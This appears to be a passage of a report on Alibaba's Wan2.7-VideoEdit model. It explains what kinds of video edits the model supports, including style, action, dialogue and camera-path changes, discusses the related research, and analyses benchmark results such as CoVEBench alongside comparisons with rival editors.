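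In April 2026, 302.AI, a company that sells access to several video models, compared Wan2.7 with ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 in a hands-on test, *Wan2.7-Video实测*. In one edit, it instructed both models to replace the surroundings with a table-tennis match and leave the person and the actions unchanged. Both kept the person and the camera movement fairly consistent, but Wan2.7 generated worse surroundings, with garbled lettering, distorted and stiff bystanders, and a ball that sometimes vanished in flight. The clip illustrates that a model can preserve the person well and still produce an unusable shot, but 302.AI used only the first output from each model, so the test can't show how often such faults occur.

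### The style of the whole clip

"Convert the entire frame to a watercolor painting style" requires changing every pixel while keeping the layout, the movements and the identity of the people recognisable. The main difficulty is consistency over time, because the brushstrokes have to move with the surfaces they depict. If the model painted each frame separately, the strokes would flicker, and if they stayed fixed on the screen, the people would seem to move behind textured glass.

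The guide also includes 8-bit pixel art, clay animation and live-action film styles. Converting a drawing or cartoon to live action is probably harder than converting it to the other styles. The model can leave out detail in watercolour, but for live action it has to add skin texture, fabric and realistic light that the drawing never had.

A reference image can also define the style. The English guide gives the confusing example "Video-to-Image: C4D Cartoon Style". The Chinese original, in Alibaba Cloud's *视频编辑2.7*, is a clearer instruction to give the video the picture's C4D cartoon style (C4D is short for Cinema 4D, a 3D graphics program). Here the model should copy the look of the image but none of its objects, the opposite of what it should do with a photograph of a sweater. The API labels both pictures as reference images, so only the wording of the instruction indicates which the user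 wants.

### A new action or emotion

All the edits so far keep the movement of the source clip, which guides where the model places everything in each frame. Changing the action removes that guide. Alibaba's example is "Make the man in the video take a spoonful of soup and drink it", followed by the usual request to keep everything else the same. The model must keep the man's face, clothes and surroundings but generate new movement for his arm, hand and mouth.

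The new movement has several stages that depend on one another. The man has to dip the spoon, lift it without spilling, open his mouth at the right moment and lower the spoon again. The spoon should come out of his mouth empty. His moving arm covers parts of the room and his body that were visible before, and uncovers others. All of this has to fit into the length of the source clip, so in a three-second clip the model would have to hurry the action or leave it unfinished.

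If the next shot in a film begins with the man's hand on the table, the new action has to end there. According to Alibaba Cloud's launch announcement, users can specify the last frame when the Wan2.7-Video suite continues a video. The editing tool has no field for a last frame, so the user can only describe the final pose in words and check the result.

One editor scored low in Xie and colleagues' tests before extra training, which suggests that action edits are hard. EvoLink, a reseller of video models, advises its customers, as a rule of thumb, to edit a clip if the movement is right and to generate a new one if the movement has to change. That advice is cautious, since Alibaba documents action edits as a normal use. It also ignores the fact that a newly generated clip does not keep the original actor's performance or the exact set.

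An emotional change affects a smaller area of the picture but isn't necessarily easier. In the guide's example, a girl's expression "becomes sad and she starts to cry". Her brow, eyes and mouth have to change together, and the tears have to run down a face that may be moving. If she is also speaking, her mouth has to form the words while looking sad, and a cheerful voice would not suit her tearful face. The Chinese version of the instruction mentions only shedding tears, which can be silent, but the English "cry" might also suggest sobbing, so it would help to specify silent tears if those are wanted.

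### New dialogue

Changing what people say requires the model to edit the sound and the picture together. Alibaba's example has two speakers. The instruction is to keep the voice and tone, to give the girl on the left the line "Mom, what color is this?" and to have the girl on the right answer "It's green, baby". To carry this out, a system has to do five things:

1. Work out which voice on the soundtrack belongs to which girl.
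2. Generate the new words in each girl's own voice.
3. Fit each line into the time available, in the right order.
4. Change the lips, jaw and cheeks so that they match the new sounds.
5. Keep the music, room noise and other sounds that were mixed with the old speech.

The model has little material for copying a voice, because the source clip is its only example. If two people speak for equal parts of a five-second clip, the model gets about two and a half seconds of each voice, possibly with music or traffic in the background. That may be enough to capture a voice's pitch and general character, but it includes only some of the sounds a speaker makes and little of their emotional range.

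Timing limits how much a user can rewrite the dialogue. At an ordinary pace of about 150 words a minute, a ten-second clip has room for 25 words, with no pauses. A replacement much longer than the original line has to be spoken faster, or it will run into the next speaker's turn. A much shorter one leaves a gap in which the speaker's mouth should be closed, although it was moving in the source. The listener's reactions can also end up mistimed, such as a nod that came at the end of the old sentence and now comes in the middle of the new one.

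Lip movements have to match the sound closely and still look like the same person's. The model has to redraw the mouth in the original light and from the original angle, including teeth and a tongue that may not have been visible before. An editor can keep unwanted changes out of the rest of the picture by laying only the new mouth over the original footage, but the frames may not line up. Alibaba Cloud specifies a fixed 30 frames a second for every output, while cinema film normally runs at 24, so the editor would first have to convert one video to the other's frame rate.

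In its launch announcement, Alibaba Cloud described dialogue editing with automatic lip synchronisation and preserved "vocal signatures", but gave no measurements of either. The example in the guide shows that Wan2.7-VideoEdit is meant to support new dialogue, but not how well the voices match or which languages work. The Chinese guide includes two English lines in a Chinese instruction, so the dialogue can at least be in a different language from the instruction.

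*Audio-sync Video Instance Editing with Granularity-Aware Mask Refiner* (2025) presents a system built on an open 5-billion-parameter Wan2.2 model. The system can change what a speaker says and the picture of the speaker together, while preserving the background and sounds from other sources. Unlike Wan2.7-VideoEdit, it needs a mask of the speaker.

Most hands-on evidence about dialogue comes from tasks other than video editing. In OpenArt's *wan 2.7 handbook*, a creator called Bob generated a video with scripted dialogue from a still image of a couple assembling IKEA furniture. The model delivered every line except the last, with suitable timing and emotion. But a still image has no voice to preserve and no earlier lip movements to replace, so his result is little evidence of how well the model edits a recorded conversation.

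### The audio setting

The `audio_setting` setting controls how the model treats sound. Its values are "auto", the default, and "origin", which keeps the original soundtrack. New dialogue needs "auto", because with "origin" the girls would move their lips to the new lines while the audience heard the old ones. For the singing girl who turns into a cat, "origin" is safer, because the model could interpret the word "singing" in the instruction as a description of sound and replace the song.

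The instruction about the soup adds an action but mentions no sound, so the default will probably leave the soundtrack as it was, without the clink of a spoon. The user can ask for a clink, but that permits the model to generate new audio, and Alibaba Cloud documents no way to protect the rest of the track. For example, neither value lets a user keep the music and replace only the speech. Someone who needs that control can keep the original sound and add the clink afterwards in editing software.

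In its table of supported models, Alibaba Cloud says the output has sound or is silent depending on the source clip. The editor therefore might not be able to add a voice to silent footage, which also has no original voice to copy.

### A new camera path

Users can change how a scene was filmed by describing the new camera movement. Alibaba's main example is "Change the camera movement to a clockwise orbit around the character". The people, their actions and the place should remain the same, but every pixel changes because the viewpoint is different. According to the instruction, the character should also follow the camera's movement. If this means the person turns to face the camera throughout, the model may never have to show the person's back, but it has to change the person's action as well as the viewpoint.

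The second example is "Change the video's camera movement to a tilt-up while simultaneously looking down", which seems to contradict itself, since a camera that tilts up does not look down. In the Chinese version, the camera rises while looking down from above, which is an ordinary crane shot. The English version mistakenly calls this a tilt. Film terms such as tilt, pan and crane have exact meanings, so using the wrong one could produce the wrong shot.

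#### Why moving the camera uncovers new surfaces

A change of framing is not always a change of viewpoint. Zooming in enlarges part of the existing picture, so the model may have to add fine detail but does not need new surfaces. Zooming out requires new scenery around the edges. Moving the camera is harder because nearby objects shift across the picture more than distant ones, which exposes what was behind them. If the camera slides sideways by a distance $b$, an object at depth $Z$ shifts by

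$$s = \frac{f\,b}{Z}$$

where $f$ is the focal length measured in pixels. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *CameraAnything*, derive $f$ from the width of the picture, $W$, and the horizontal angle it covers, $\alpha$:

$$f = \frac{W}{2\tan(\alpha/2)}$$

For a picture 1,280 pixels wide that covers 65 degrees, the focal length $f$ is about 1,000 pixels. Suppose the camera slides half a metre to one side. A person 2 metres away shifts by 1,000 × 0.5 / 2 = 250 pixels, and a wall 10 metres away shifts by only 50 pixels. A strip of wall up to 200 pixels wide that was hidden behind the person comes into view. In a full orbit, the model may also have to show the back of the person's head and the side of the room where the original camera stood.

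Some of these surfaces may be visible elsewhere in the clip, for instance if the person steps aside two seconds later. A good system would copy those and invent only what the camera never filmed. No method can recover unfilmed surfaces from the clip alone, so the best possible result there is plausible scenery that stays the same while it is in view.

#### Rebuilding the scene or generating it again

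Researchers have tried two main approaches. One is to estimate the depth of every pixel, use it to build a rough 3D version of the scene, and render that version from the new viewpoint. TrajectoryCrafter, for example, uses estimated depth to warp the scene along the new path and fills the gaps with a diffusion model, according to *CamWorldQA* (2026). This approach gives the model explicit guidance about where things belong, but errors in the estimated depth bend the picture and leave holes in it.

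The other approach trains a video generator to produce the new view directly from the source clip and the desired camera path. In *ReCamMaster*, Bai, Xia and colleagues (2025) did this at Kuaishou, the Chinese company behind the Kling video models. Their system describes the camera in each frame with 12 numbers, nine for its orientation and three for its position. They left out the original camera's path because it is difficult to estimate accurately from ordinary footage, so the model has to infer it from the picture.

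Training such a system requires videos of the same moment from several viewpoints. Bai and colleagues rendered them in Unreal Engine 5, with animated characters in 40 detailed 3D environments. Ten synchronised cameras recorded each of 13,600 scenes along different paths, producing 136,000 videos. During training, the model received one of a scene's ten videos as the source and had to reproduce another.

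The researchers also trained the model to generate missing parts of a scene. They replaced the whole source clip with noise in a fifth of the training examples, and everything except the first frame in another fifth, so the model had to construct most of the scene itself. Bai and colleagues report that this made the model better at producing coherent objects that the source does not show. The method suits fictional scenes, but a convincing object in the new view is not evidence that the object was there.

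#### What later systems improved

ReCamMaster's training videos all begin from the same camera position, and its output opens with the source's first frame. Li and colleagues removed this restriction. They rendered 20 synchronised clips of each scene, some with sudden cuts to another viewpoint and some with a different focal length. Their system, built on a small Wan2.1 model, can turn one continuous shot into a sequence with several cuts.

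They tested it on 50 real videos with six new camera paths each. The camera's direction was off by 2.76 degrees on average, compared with 5.12 for ReCamMaster and 13.99 for TrajectoryCrafter. The comparison somewhat favours the newer system, because the test paths included cuts that ReCamMaster was not built to produce. ReCamMaster kept the subject more consistent over the clip, scoring 0.909 out of 1 against 0.841. Li and colleagues say this is because it keeps more of the original pixels and generates less new content. A system can therefore score high on consistency by hardly moving the camera, so a fair test has to measure camera accuracy as well.

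In tests on rendered scenes, where the correct view is known, moving the camera was harder than zooming. On a standard measure of similarity to the correct video, Li and colleagues' system scored 14.1 decibels for a new camera path and 20.0 when only the focal length changed. These scores correspond to typical errors of roughly 20 and 10 per cent of the full brightness range. Part of the larger error is unavoidable, because even a plausible guess about a wall hidden in the original video will differ from the real wall.

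Qiao, An and colleagues (2026) argue in *Track2View* that ReCamMaster becomes less accurate when the viewpoint changes a lot, because it has no explicit information about where each part of the source should appear. Their system follows 1,152 points on the scene's surfaces through the clip and calculates where each would appear in the new camera's view. It also collects each point's appearance over time, so a surface hidden in one frame, such as a patch of wall, can take its texture from another. On 400 videos, this reduced errors in the camera's direction by 30 to 65 per cent and in its position by 61 to 72 per cent, compared with leading earlier methods.

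Researchers disagree about how useful a rebuilt 3D scene is. *Beyond Inpainting* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes an "Inpainting Trap", in which a model given a warped scene merely patches the holes, and the people in it change appearance. Its method uses the 3D scene only to make a depth video, which conveys the camera movement, and supplies the content separately. *WorldForge V2* (2026) instead uses warped pictures as guidance and reports accurate camera movement without retraining the generator. In its comparisons, competing methods more often produced flattened shapes, floating structures and implausible scenery in newly revealed areas. Each team tested its own system against others, so the rankings are less reliable than the descriptions of faults. Those faults are worth checking for in any edited camera path.

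These systems are also becoming faster. *FlashRender* (2026) re-renders a scene along a new camera path in four passes through its network. It matches the quality of slower systems with a twenty-fifth of their sampling computation. It takes seconds, whereas Alibaba tells Wan2.7-VideoEdit customers to expect to wait minutes.

#### Words instead of coordinates

The research systems take an exact camera path as input, while a user of Wan2.7-VideoEdit can only describe one. The API has no field for the angle, distance or speed of an orbit. A user can write "90 degrees" in the instruction, but Alibaba does not document how closely the model follows such figures. This matters little for a social media clip, but a visual effects team that has to add a digital object later needs to know exactly where the camera was.

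Alibaba has published a method of controlling viewpoints with words, though for a different model, Wan-Animate-2. Its researchers rendered scenes from 48 viewpoints, combining 12 directions around a character with 4 heights. According to Wan-AI, they labelled these viewpoints in plain language, such as "right 60-degree view", and trained a small addition to the model on them. Such labels are easy to use but coarse, since the directions are 30 degrees apart. It is unknown whether Wan2.7-VideoEdit learned camera movements in the same way.

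### Copying actions, camera paths and effects

The last group of edits keeps the movement of the source clip and discards most of the picture. Alibaba calls this "video migration" in its API reference. The single-person example is a prompt to have the person in a reference image "imitate the actions of the person in the video".

The person who performs a movement and the person it is transferred to seldom have the same proportions. Copying an adult dancer's exact hand positions onto a child, for example, would stretch the child's arms. Wan-AI's paper on Wan-Animate-2 distinguishes three earlier ways of transferring movement. Some systems reduce the dancer to a skeleton, but errors in the skeleton carry over, and the new person can start to resemble the original dancer. Others compress the movement into a compact code, which loses small expressions and finger movements. A third group gives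 the whole clip to the network, which preserves the detail but takes a lot of computation.

Wan-Animate-2 uses the original clip directly but reduces the computation. It processes the clip in a separate branch, and each moment of the new video draws only on the same moment of the original. In a blind study by its developers, participants preferred it to the earlier Wan-Animate in more than 70 per cent of comparisons. This shows what Alibaba can achieve with a specialised model, but the study did not test Wan2.7-VideoEdit, which may work differently.

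Alibaba recommends different models for copying actions. The guide recommends Wan2.7-VideoEdit for copying the actions, camera movement or effects of a specific video. Alibaba Cloud's page about choosing a model recommends wan2.2-animate-move for transferring movement to a character in a still image, and notes that the background stays unchanged. These recommendations are compatible if the user chooses wan2.2-animate-move to animate a photograph without changing its setting, and Wan2.7-VideoEdit when the person should also appear in a new setting.

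The editor's group example turns the actions of five people into five people singing and playing instruments at a roadside stall. The model has to adapt the movements to objects that the source does not contain. For example, a raised arm might become an arm on the neck of a guitar. The playing may look less convincing the more closely the model copies the original poses.

In the guide's example of copying a camera path, the fast camera movement of the source clip carries over to an awards ceremony, where a woman from a reference image walks the red carpet. The model receives only a sequence of pictures, in which an object may shift because the camera moved, because the object moved, or both. After separating these two causes, the model has to apply the camera path to a scene with different distances. It cannot copy the shifts themselves, because the same camera movement shifts a nearby photographer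 in the picture much more than a distant building, as the formula for $s$ shows.

302.AI also tested this by asking the models to reuse a clip's camera movement in a new scene. The camera had to follow a woman down a neon-lit alley, let her walk out of the frame and then travel through a passage into a bar. *Wan2.7-Video实测* reports that Seedance 2.0 reproduced the movement almost completely but added an unrequested long-haired man, while Wan2.7 did poorly on camera movement, the look of the picture, the physics of the person's movements and sound. It is unclear from the report which of the four Wan2.7 models handled the task, so the result is only weak evidence about the editor.

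Visual effects are the least clearly defined thing to copy. One example applies a clip's effects to a long-haired woman at a party without naming the effects. If glowing particles swirl around a dancer in a clip, the effect could be only the particles, or it could also include the coloured light on her skin and the way the particles respond to her hands. A user can reduce the ambiguity by also describing the effect in words.

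### What the announcement promised for the whole suite

Audio input is not the only feature in Alibaba Cloud's launch announcement that has no counterpart in the documentation of the editor.

| Announced for Wan2.7-Video | Documented for Wan2.7-VideoEdit |
|---|---|
| Audio clips as input, for example to change the weather | No separate audio input; the user describes the weather in words |
| Up to five characters, each with a custom voice and look | Up to four reference images and no field for a voice sample |
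| More than 50 emotional expressions | One example, a girl who becomes sad and cries; no list |
| Dozens of camera movements | Two examples of a new path, plus copying a path from a clip |
| Thousands of style combinations | A handful of examples, and the option of a reference image |
| Images with several panels that set out a story | Reference images for people, clothes, objects or a style |
| New dialogue with matching lips and the same voice | One example with two new lines and a request to keep the voice |

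The editor may have abilities that the documentation doesn't list. Since it accepts free text, users can ask for any of 50 emotions, and many may work. The documented limits on inputs are firmer, because a user cannot submit an audio clip if the API doesn't accept one. The figure of five characters is also easy to misread. In the guide's example with five performers, the model copies their movements but does not have to match five particular faces or voices.

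The lack of an audio input matters most for dialogue. A film company may want to use its own actor's recording of a new line instead of a generated voice, but it cannot submit the recording to Wan2.7-VideoEdit. The company can have the model generate the line and then replace the sound in ordinary editing software, but the lips will follow the timing of the generated speech, so the actor would have to record the line again to match.

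## How reliably does it carry out instructions?

Alibaba's guides explain what users can ask of Wan2.7-VideoEdit but give no success rate. The most detailed outside measurement comes from *CoVEBench* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a standard test of video editing released in June 2026. Wan2.7 carried out about 57 per cent of the requested edits without failing any check on the edit. The paper calls the model only "Wan2.7", but the suite uses its editing model to change existing clips, so the results almost certainly describe Wan2.7-VideoEdit.

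### How CoVEBench scores an edit

The test contains 416 source videos of 3 to 21 seconds and 626 instructions. The instructions average about three edits and 45 words each, whereas most earlier tests used instructions of about eight words. The researchers drew up 83 combinations of edit types. Language models then picked a combination that suited each video and wrote the instruction, and people removed the unsuitable ones.

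Language models also drafted the questions for checking the results, and human reviewers kept about two-thirds of them. The final checklists contain 9,990 questions, about 16 per instruction. Alibaba's multimodal language model Qwen3.5-122B-A10B answers them from the videos. To test its accuracy, the researchers had people answer the same questions about 100 edits by Wan2.7 and Kiwi-Edit, and their answers matched the model's more than 93 per cent of the time.

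One of the clips shows an espresso machine filling a glass cup. The instruction asks for a white wall instead of the black background, and for two more double-walled cups, one on each side of the first, filled with espresso and topped with crema. Everything else should stay the same. The checklist splits the request into three edits:

| Edit | Did it happen? | Does it look real? |
|---|---|---|
| Two more cups | Exactly three cups? In a row? All double-walled? | Is any cup floating or badly blurred? |
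| Espresso in the new cups | Dark espresso in both? Crema on both? | Is the coffee in the side cups still? Does the middle cup stay full without overflowing? Does the poured coffee fall unnaturally? |
| White background | Is the background white? | No question |

The instruction-following score is the share of correct results in the middle column, and the realism score is the share in the right-hand column. The combined score, which the paper calls union accuracy, counts an edit as successful only if it passes every question in its row.

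If a model gives one of the new cups a single wall and shows coffee pouring into a full middle cup that never overflows, it passes five of the six questions about the instruction (83 per cent) and three of the four about realism (75 per cent). But the first mistake makes the edit to the cups fail and the second makes the edit to the coffee fail, so only the background passes and the combined score is 33 per cent.

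Separate questions test preservation. For this clip, they cover the streams of coffee, the camera framing and the metal surface of the machine. The judge compares the two videos and scores each item from 1 to 10. A 10 means no visible difference, a 7 means the shape is visibly distorted, and a 5 means an obvious change, such as a missing logo. The judge should not deduct points for natural consequences of the edit, such as the reflection of a new object.

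Checklists are laborious to write, but CLIP, the usual automatic alternative, works badly. It compares the whole video with a description of the intended result, and most of the picture matches that description whether or not the edit has happened. Eight open models all scored between 22.1 and 23.4 on CLIP. VACE, the model behind Alibaba's older editor, scored higher than a model called ReCo even though VACE mostly failed to make the edits.

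### Wan2.7's results

The researchers tested two closed models, Wan2.7 and HappyHorse 1.0, and eight open ones. The table gives scores out of 100 for both closed models and four of the open ones. Those four include OmniWeaving, which had the best combined score among open models, and Ditto, an editor trained on synthetic examples.

| Model | Following instructions | Realism | Combined | Preservation |
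|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan2.7 | 82.02 | 79.97 | 56.89 | 87.90 |
| HappyHorse 1.0 | 76.54 | 84.52 | 55.18 | 92.73 |
| OmniWeaving | 57.18 | 61.75 | 30.14 | 85.05 |
| Kiwi-Edit | 53.90 | 56.13 | 29.03 | 79.51 |
| Ditto | 49.45 | 60.69 | 26.50 | 58.02 |
| VACE | 22.92 | 41.35 | 9.69 | 81.73 |

Wan2.7 completed nearly twice as many edits as the best open model. Its lead over HappyHorse 1.0 in the combined score is too small to mean much. The test contains roughly 1,900 edits, so chance alone could move each model's score by about two points in either direction. The two models differ more in the individual scores that make up the combined one. Wan2.7 more often does what the user asked, while HappyHorse 1.0 makes edits that look more natural and disturb the rest of the clip less.

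A model that returned the source clip unchanged would get a perfect preservation score, so preservation scores need to be read alongside the others. VACE comes close to returning the clip unchanged, but the test is also unfair to it, because it normally works with masks and settings and here received only text. Ditto, by contrast, makes many edits but damages much of what should have stayed the same.

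Wan2.7 can average 87.90 and still alter pixels it was not asked to edit. *CoVEBench* also measures structural similarity, which compares brightness patterns in matching frames and equals 1 when they are identical. Wan2.7 scored 0.482, compared with 0.762 for Lucy Edit, an open model that changes less. Some of the shortfall is legitimate, because a requested camera movement shifts the whole picture. Even so, a background that looks unchanged to a viewer may not line up with the original when an editor overlays the two clips.

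### Why the combined score is so much lower

Wan2.7 passes 82 per cent of questions about the instruction and 80 per cent of those about realism. If each edit had to pass one question of each kind, and failures were unrelated, it would succeed in 0.82 × 0.80, or about 66 per cent of cases. Its actual success rate is 57 per cent, because most edits have to pass more than two questions. With four questions, an 81 per cent chance of passing each and unrelated failures, the rate would be 0.81⁴, or about 43 per cent. The actual rate is higher than that, which suggests that failures tend to cluster, so a new cup that goes wrong probably fails several questions at once.

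*CoVEBench* scores each edit separately, but a user who asks for three changes usually needs all three. If each had an independent 57 per cent chance of success, all three would succeed in only about 18 per cent of clips. That share would be higher if successful edits tended to fall in the same clips, though it could hardly exceed 57 per cent. An editor making three changes will probably need several attempts or some repair by hand.

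Simpler requests probably succeed more often. The researchers tested three open models, InsV2V, Kiwi-Edit and Lucy Edit, and found that accuracy fell as the number of edits rose from one or two to four or more, and as instructions and clips got longer. They did not repeat this analysis for Wan2.7, but there is no obvious reason to expect a different result. Most of Alibaba's own example instructions involve a single change, such as removing a train. *CoVEBench* is much more demanding. One instruction on its project page, for a video of a person preparing fruit and yogurt, involves different fruit, a different action, a spoon instead of a knife, a new place for the knife and different movements for each hand.

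### Which kinds of edit fail most often

Changes to the camera, to movement and to individual subjects were harder than changes to the background or style, for closed as well as open models. The paper gives exact scores by type of edit only for the open models. These are the best combined scores that any of them achieved:

| Kind of edit | Best open score (%) | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Style | 87.88 | OmniWeaving |
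| Background | 79.67 | OmniWeaving |
| Visual effects | 66.42 | Ditto |
| Adding a subject | 60.80 | OmniWeaving |
| Removing a subject | 58.97 | ICVE |
| Replacing a subject | 51.85 | ReCo |
| Changing a subject's features | 49.60 | OmniWeaving |
| Moving something in the picture | 38.14 | OmniWeaving, ReCo |
| Motion | 31.88 | ICVE |
| Camera | 23.05 | ICVE |

The low scores for camera and motion edits fit the difficulties described earlier. The high scores for style and background edits are more surprising, because these edits change most or all of the picture yet succeeded more often than adding one object. When the layout stays the same, how much of the picture changes is therefore a poor guide to difficulty. A watercolour style can look right in many ways, whereas an added cup has to be in the right place, in the right number and of the right size.

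The scoring may explain part of the difference. In the espresso example, the white background has to pass one question and the new coffee has to pass five, so the background would score higher even if a model were equally good at both. The gap between style and camera edits is far too wide for scoring alone to explain, but smaller differences in the table may not reflect real differences in difficulty.

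### What goes wrong in Wan2.7's videos

For a closer look at failures, the researchers took the same 100 test cases for five models and counted four types of error. Wan2.7 had 232 errors and the open models had between 305 and 382. The paper gives totals and percentages, from which the counts for Wan2.7 follow:

- **Edits not carried out: 94.** An edit counts if it fails at least one question about the instruction. With about three edits per clip, that is nearly a third of them.
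- **Unwanted changes: 40.** These are things that should have stayed the same but received 5 points or fewer for preservation.
- **Physical errors: 51.** The judge records at most one per video, so about half the videos contained something physically implausible.
- **Visual damage: 47.** This category includes ghostly duplicates, warped limbs and objects that appear or vanish.

Wan2.7 had more physical errors than three of the four open models, including Kiwi-Edit, which had 32. This is probably because Wan2.7 attempts more. A model that doesn't carry out a request to make a man stand up cannot get the movement wrong. The researchers also observed that closed models often blend new objects badly into the scene, so the objects look like stickers pasted onto the footage.

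One of the paper's examples shows several of these faults together. The clip shows a man sitting on a balcony with a laptop. The instruction is to have him stand up and lean against a pillar, move him to the far left, remove the laptop and hold the camera still. Wan2.7 did not clearly make him stand and lean, left some camera movement and produced ghosting around his body. HappyHorse 1.0 moved him and made him look down, but he did not stand up and the camera kept moving. Most of the open models hardly made the edits and mainly blurred the original.

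The researchers told the judge to search for flaws with extreme attention to detail, so it applied a stricter standard for physical errors and visual damage than an ordinary viewer would. A slightly wrong shadow could count as a physical error, so even if half the videos have such a flaw, fewer than half may be unusable. The strict standard is appropriate for close-ups or videos shown on a cinema screen.

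### How far to trust the scores

Several of the researchers work for Kuaishou, whose Kling models compete with Alibaba's. This commercial interest seems unlikely to have affected the result, because the test did not include Kling and Wan2.7 had the highest combined score.

A more serious concern is that an Alibaba model was judging an Alibaba model. It could favour familiar-looking output or miss faults that both models share. The comparison with human answers is partly reassuring because it included Wan2.7's videos, and agreement was high even after correction for chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect). But when the researchers asked people to compare whole videos, they used only output from VACE, OmniWeaving, Kiwi-Edit and Ditto, so the study did not test whether people prefer Wan2.7 or HappyHorse 1.0.

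Judging mistakes also affect the combined score more than its parts. If the judge gets 7 per cent of answers wrong and an edit has four questions, it will make at least one mistake on roughly a quarter of edits. A single mistake fails a perfect edit, but a bad edit passes only if the judge misses every fault in it, so the true success rate may be somewhat higher than 57 per cent.

The test has other limits. Its instructions are text only, so they do not cover tasks such as copying a sweater from a reference image. They also exclude sound, which the judge is told to ignore, so new dialogue is untested. Only two closed systems are included, too few to show where Wan2.7 stands among commercial editors. The paper lists settings for the eight open models but not for Wan2.7, so it is unclear whether Alibaba's automatic rewriting was on or how the researchers handled source videos longer than the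 editor's ten-second limit.

### Making several edits together or one at a time

A user who wants three changes can request them all in one instruction or make them one at a time, checking each result before submitting it for the next edit. The researchers found that making the edits one at a time worked worse, with a combined score of 23.70 per cent, compared with 30.63 per cent for edits made together. The score for following instructions fell from 56.56 to 48.68 per cent, and the score for realism fell from 56.48 to 51.62 per cent.

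They give two reasons. Later edits often overwrote earlier ones, and faults in the intermediate videos grew as each new edit built on them. The second reason fits the compression loss described earlier.

The paper does not name the models behind this comparison. The score of 30.63 is close to OmniWeaving's and Kiwi-Edit's and far below Wan2.7's 56.89, so the researchers probably used open models. A stronger editor might lose less at each step, but the same two problems should affect Wan2.7-VideoEdit to some degree.

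This finding is a reason not to refine a clip through a long chain of small corrections. If the first result has the right coat but the wrong weather, it is better to return to the source clip with a revised instruction that covers both, although the new attempt may lose the good coat. When the coat and the weather affect different parts of the picture, an editor can instead make each edit separately from the source clip and combine the results in ordinary software, provided the frames line up.

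For long videos, *Thinking on Shots* (2026) describes an agent that separates a complex request into individual instructions before passing them to HappyHorse 1.0. The simpler alternative cuts the video into pieces of equal length and applies the whole request to each one, which is wasteful when one instruction concerns only the opening shot and another only the last. The agent's approach is compatible with the *CoVEBench* result because assigning instructions to the right shots does not require editing the same footage repeatedly.

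Developers are also training models for combined edits. *CoinVE-Edit* (Long, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is an open editor built on Wan2.1 that carries out two to five instructions in a single pass. It predicts a separate mask for each instruction, which should help keep a new hat from affecting the wall behind it. On its developers' test of 361 cases, it scored between 88 and 90 out of 100 on three measures of edit accuracy, compared with 85 to 88 for ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 and 81 to 89 for Kling O3. The test does not include Wan2.7, and CoinVE-Edit handles only additions, removals, replacements and new backgrounds. Still, the wide gap that *CoVEBench* found between open and closed models in June may already have narrowed for these common edits.

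### Vague instructions

The instructions in *CoVEBench* spell out every change, which real users often don't do. In *Aurora*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested 150 requests that leave something out. Some name a brand or artwork without providing a picture of it, and others describe the goal indirectly, such as "Change the blue item to a vehicle that runs much faster". The researchers added a language-model agent that rewrites the request, finds a reference image or marks the region to change before the video editor starts. With the agent, their own editor's score rose from 74.7 to 87.9 out of 100.

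On two other tests, where the instructions were already clear, the agent only rewrote the text. Kiwi-Edit's score still rose from 3.02 to 3.29 out of 5, and UniVideo, another open editor, rose from 6.12 to 6.48 out of 10. These results support Alibaba's decision to rewrite instructions by default, but its rewriter is a different system, and nobody outside the company has measured its effect on Wan2.7-VideoEdit.

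An added planning step can also make edits worse. In the test with vague requests, the agent lowered Kiwi-Edit's object-removal score from 69.0 to 57.8. Yu and colleagues also had to train their agent not to drop conditions the user had stated. Alibaba's rewriter could similarly drop a request to keep the river unchanged, so turning rewriting off is worth trying when an edit repeatedly ignores a clearly stated condition.

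### Tests that include sound

A second academic study of Wan2.7 as an editor, *AVE-Compass* (2026), appeared in July 2026 and covers both picture and sound. It counts errors in following the instruction and in preserving the rest of the video:

| | Wan2.7 | HappyHorse | Gemini Omni | Seedance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture: instruction not followed | 32 | 39 | 40 | 88 |
| Picture: unwanted changes | 27 | 34 | 28 | 28 |
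| Sound: instruction not followed | 69 | 78 | 144 | 133 |

Wan2.7 had the fewest errors of these four models in every row. As in *CoVEBench*, it followed instructions about the picture better than HappyHorse. The two studies disagree about which of these two models preserves the picture better; *CoVEBench* put HappyHorse clearly ahead. Wan2.7 led in following instructions about sound partly because Seedance and Google's Gemini Omni often returned the source clip unedited.

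Wan2.7 nevertheless made more errors with sound than with the picture, 166 compared with 59. Of the sound errors, 69 were failures to follow instructions and 97 were failures to preserve sound that should have stayed the same. These counts cover all kinds of audio edits, so they don't measure how well the model replaces a line of dialogue in the speaker's own voice.

*AVE-Compass* also compared the soundtracks before and after edits that should change only the picture. Their similarity was 0.759 for Wan2.7, compared with 0.999 for HappyHorse and 0.978 for Gemini Omni. Wan2.7 evidently changes the sound in some clips without being asked, which is a strong reason to choose the "origin" audio setting for picture-only edits.

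The study also tested an agent that works with Wan. The agent made 20 errors in following instructions about the picture and 48 about sound, compared with 32 and 69 for Wan2.7 alone. As with the agent from Yu and colleagues, some failures seem to come from how the request reaches the video model, and preparing the request better can prevent them.

Some other studies give Wan2.7 high scores for abilities other than editing footage. *WBench* (2026) gives "Wan 2.7" 84.0 for "event editing", the highest score among nine models, against an average of 62.9. In that test, a model generates a scene from text and then responds to further instructions about what happens in it. The model has no recorded footage to preserve, so the score is evidence about Alibaba's video generation and not about Wan2.7-VideoEdit.

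## How do rival models edit video, and where does Wan2.7 stand?

Both closed models in *CoVEBench*, Wan2.7 and HappyHorse 1.0, come from Alibaba, so the benchmark doesn't show how Wan2.7 compares with other companies' editors. The main rivals are Runway's Aleph, Kuaishou's Kling, ByteDance's Seedance, Google's Gemini Omni Flash, Luma AI's Ray3 and xAI's Grok Imagine. Wan2.7 also competes with Alibaba's newer Wan3.0. JD, a Chinese online retailer, has developed JoyAI-Video-Edit, which edits a video while it plays.

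### What the rivals accept and what they cost

Runway accepts longer clips than Wan2.7-VideoEdit, which has a ten-second limit. RCTV's *ai video stack 2026* describes a Runway tool, most likely Aleph 2.0, that edits up to 30 seconds of video at 1080p, including multi-shot sequences. A one-minute scene would need two jobs in Runway and six in Wan2.7-VideoEdit.

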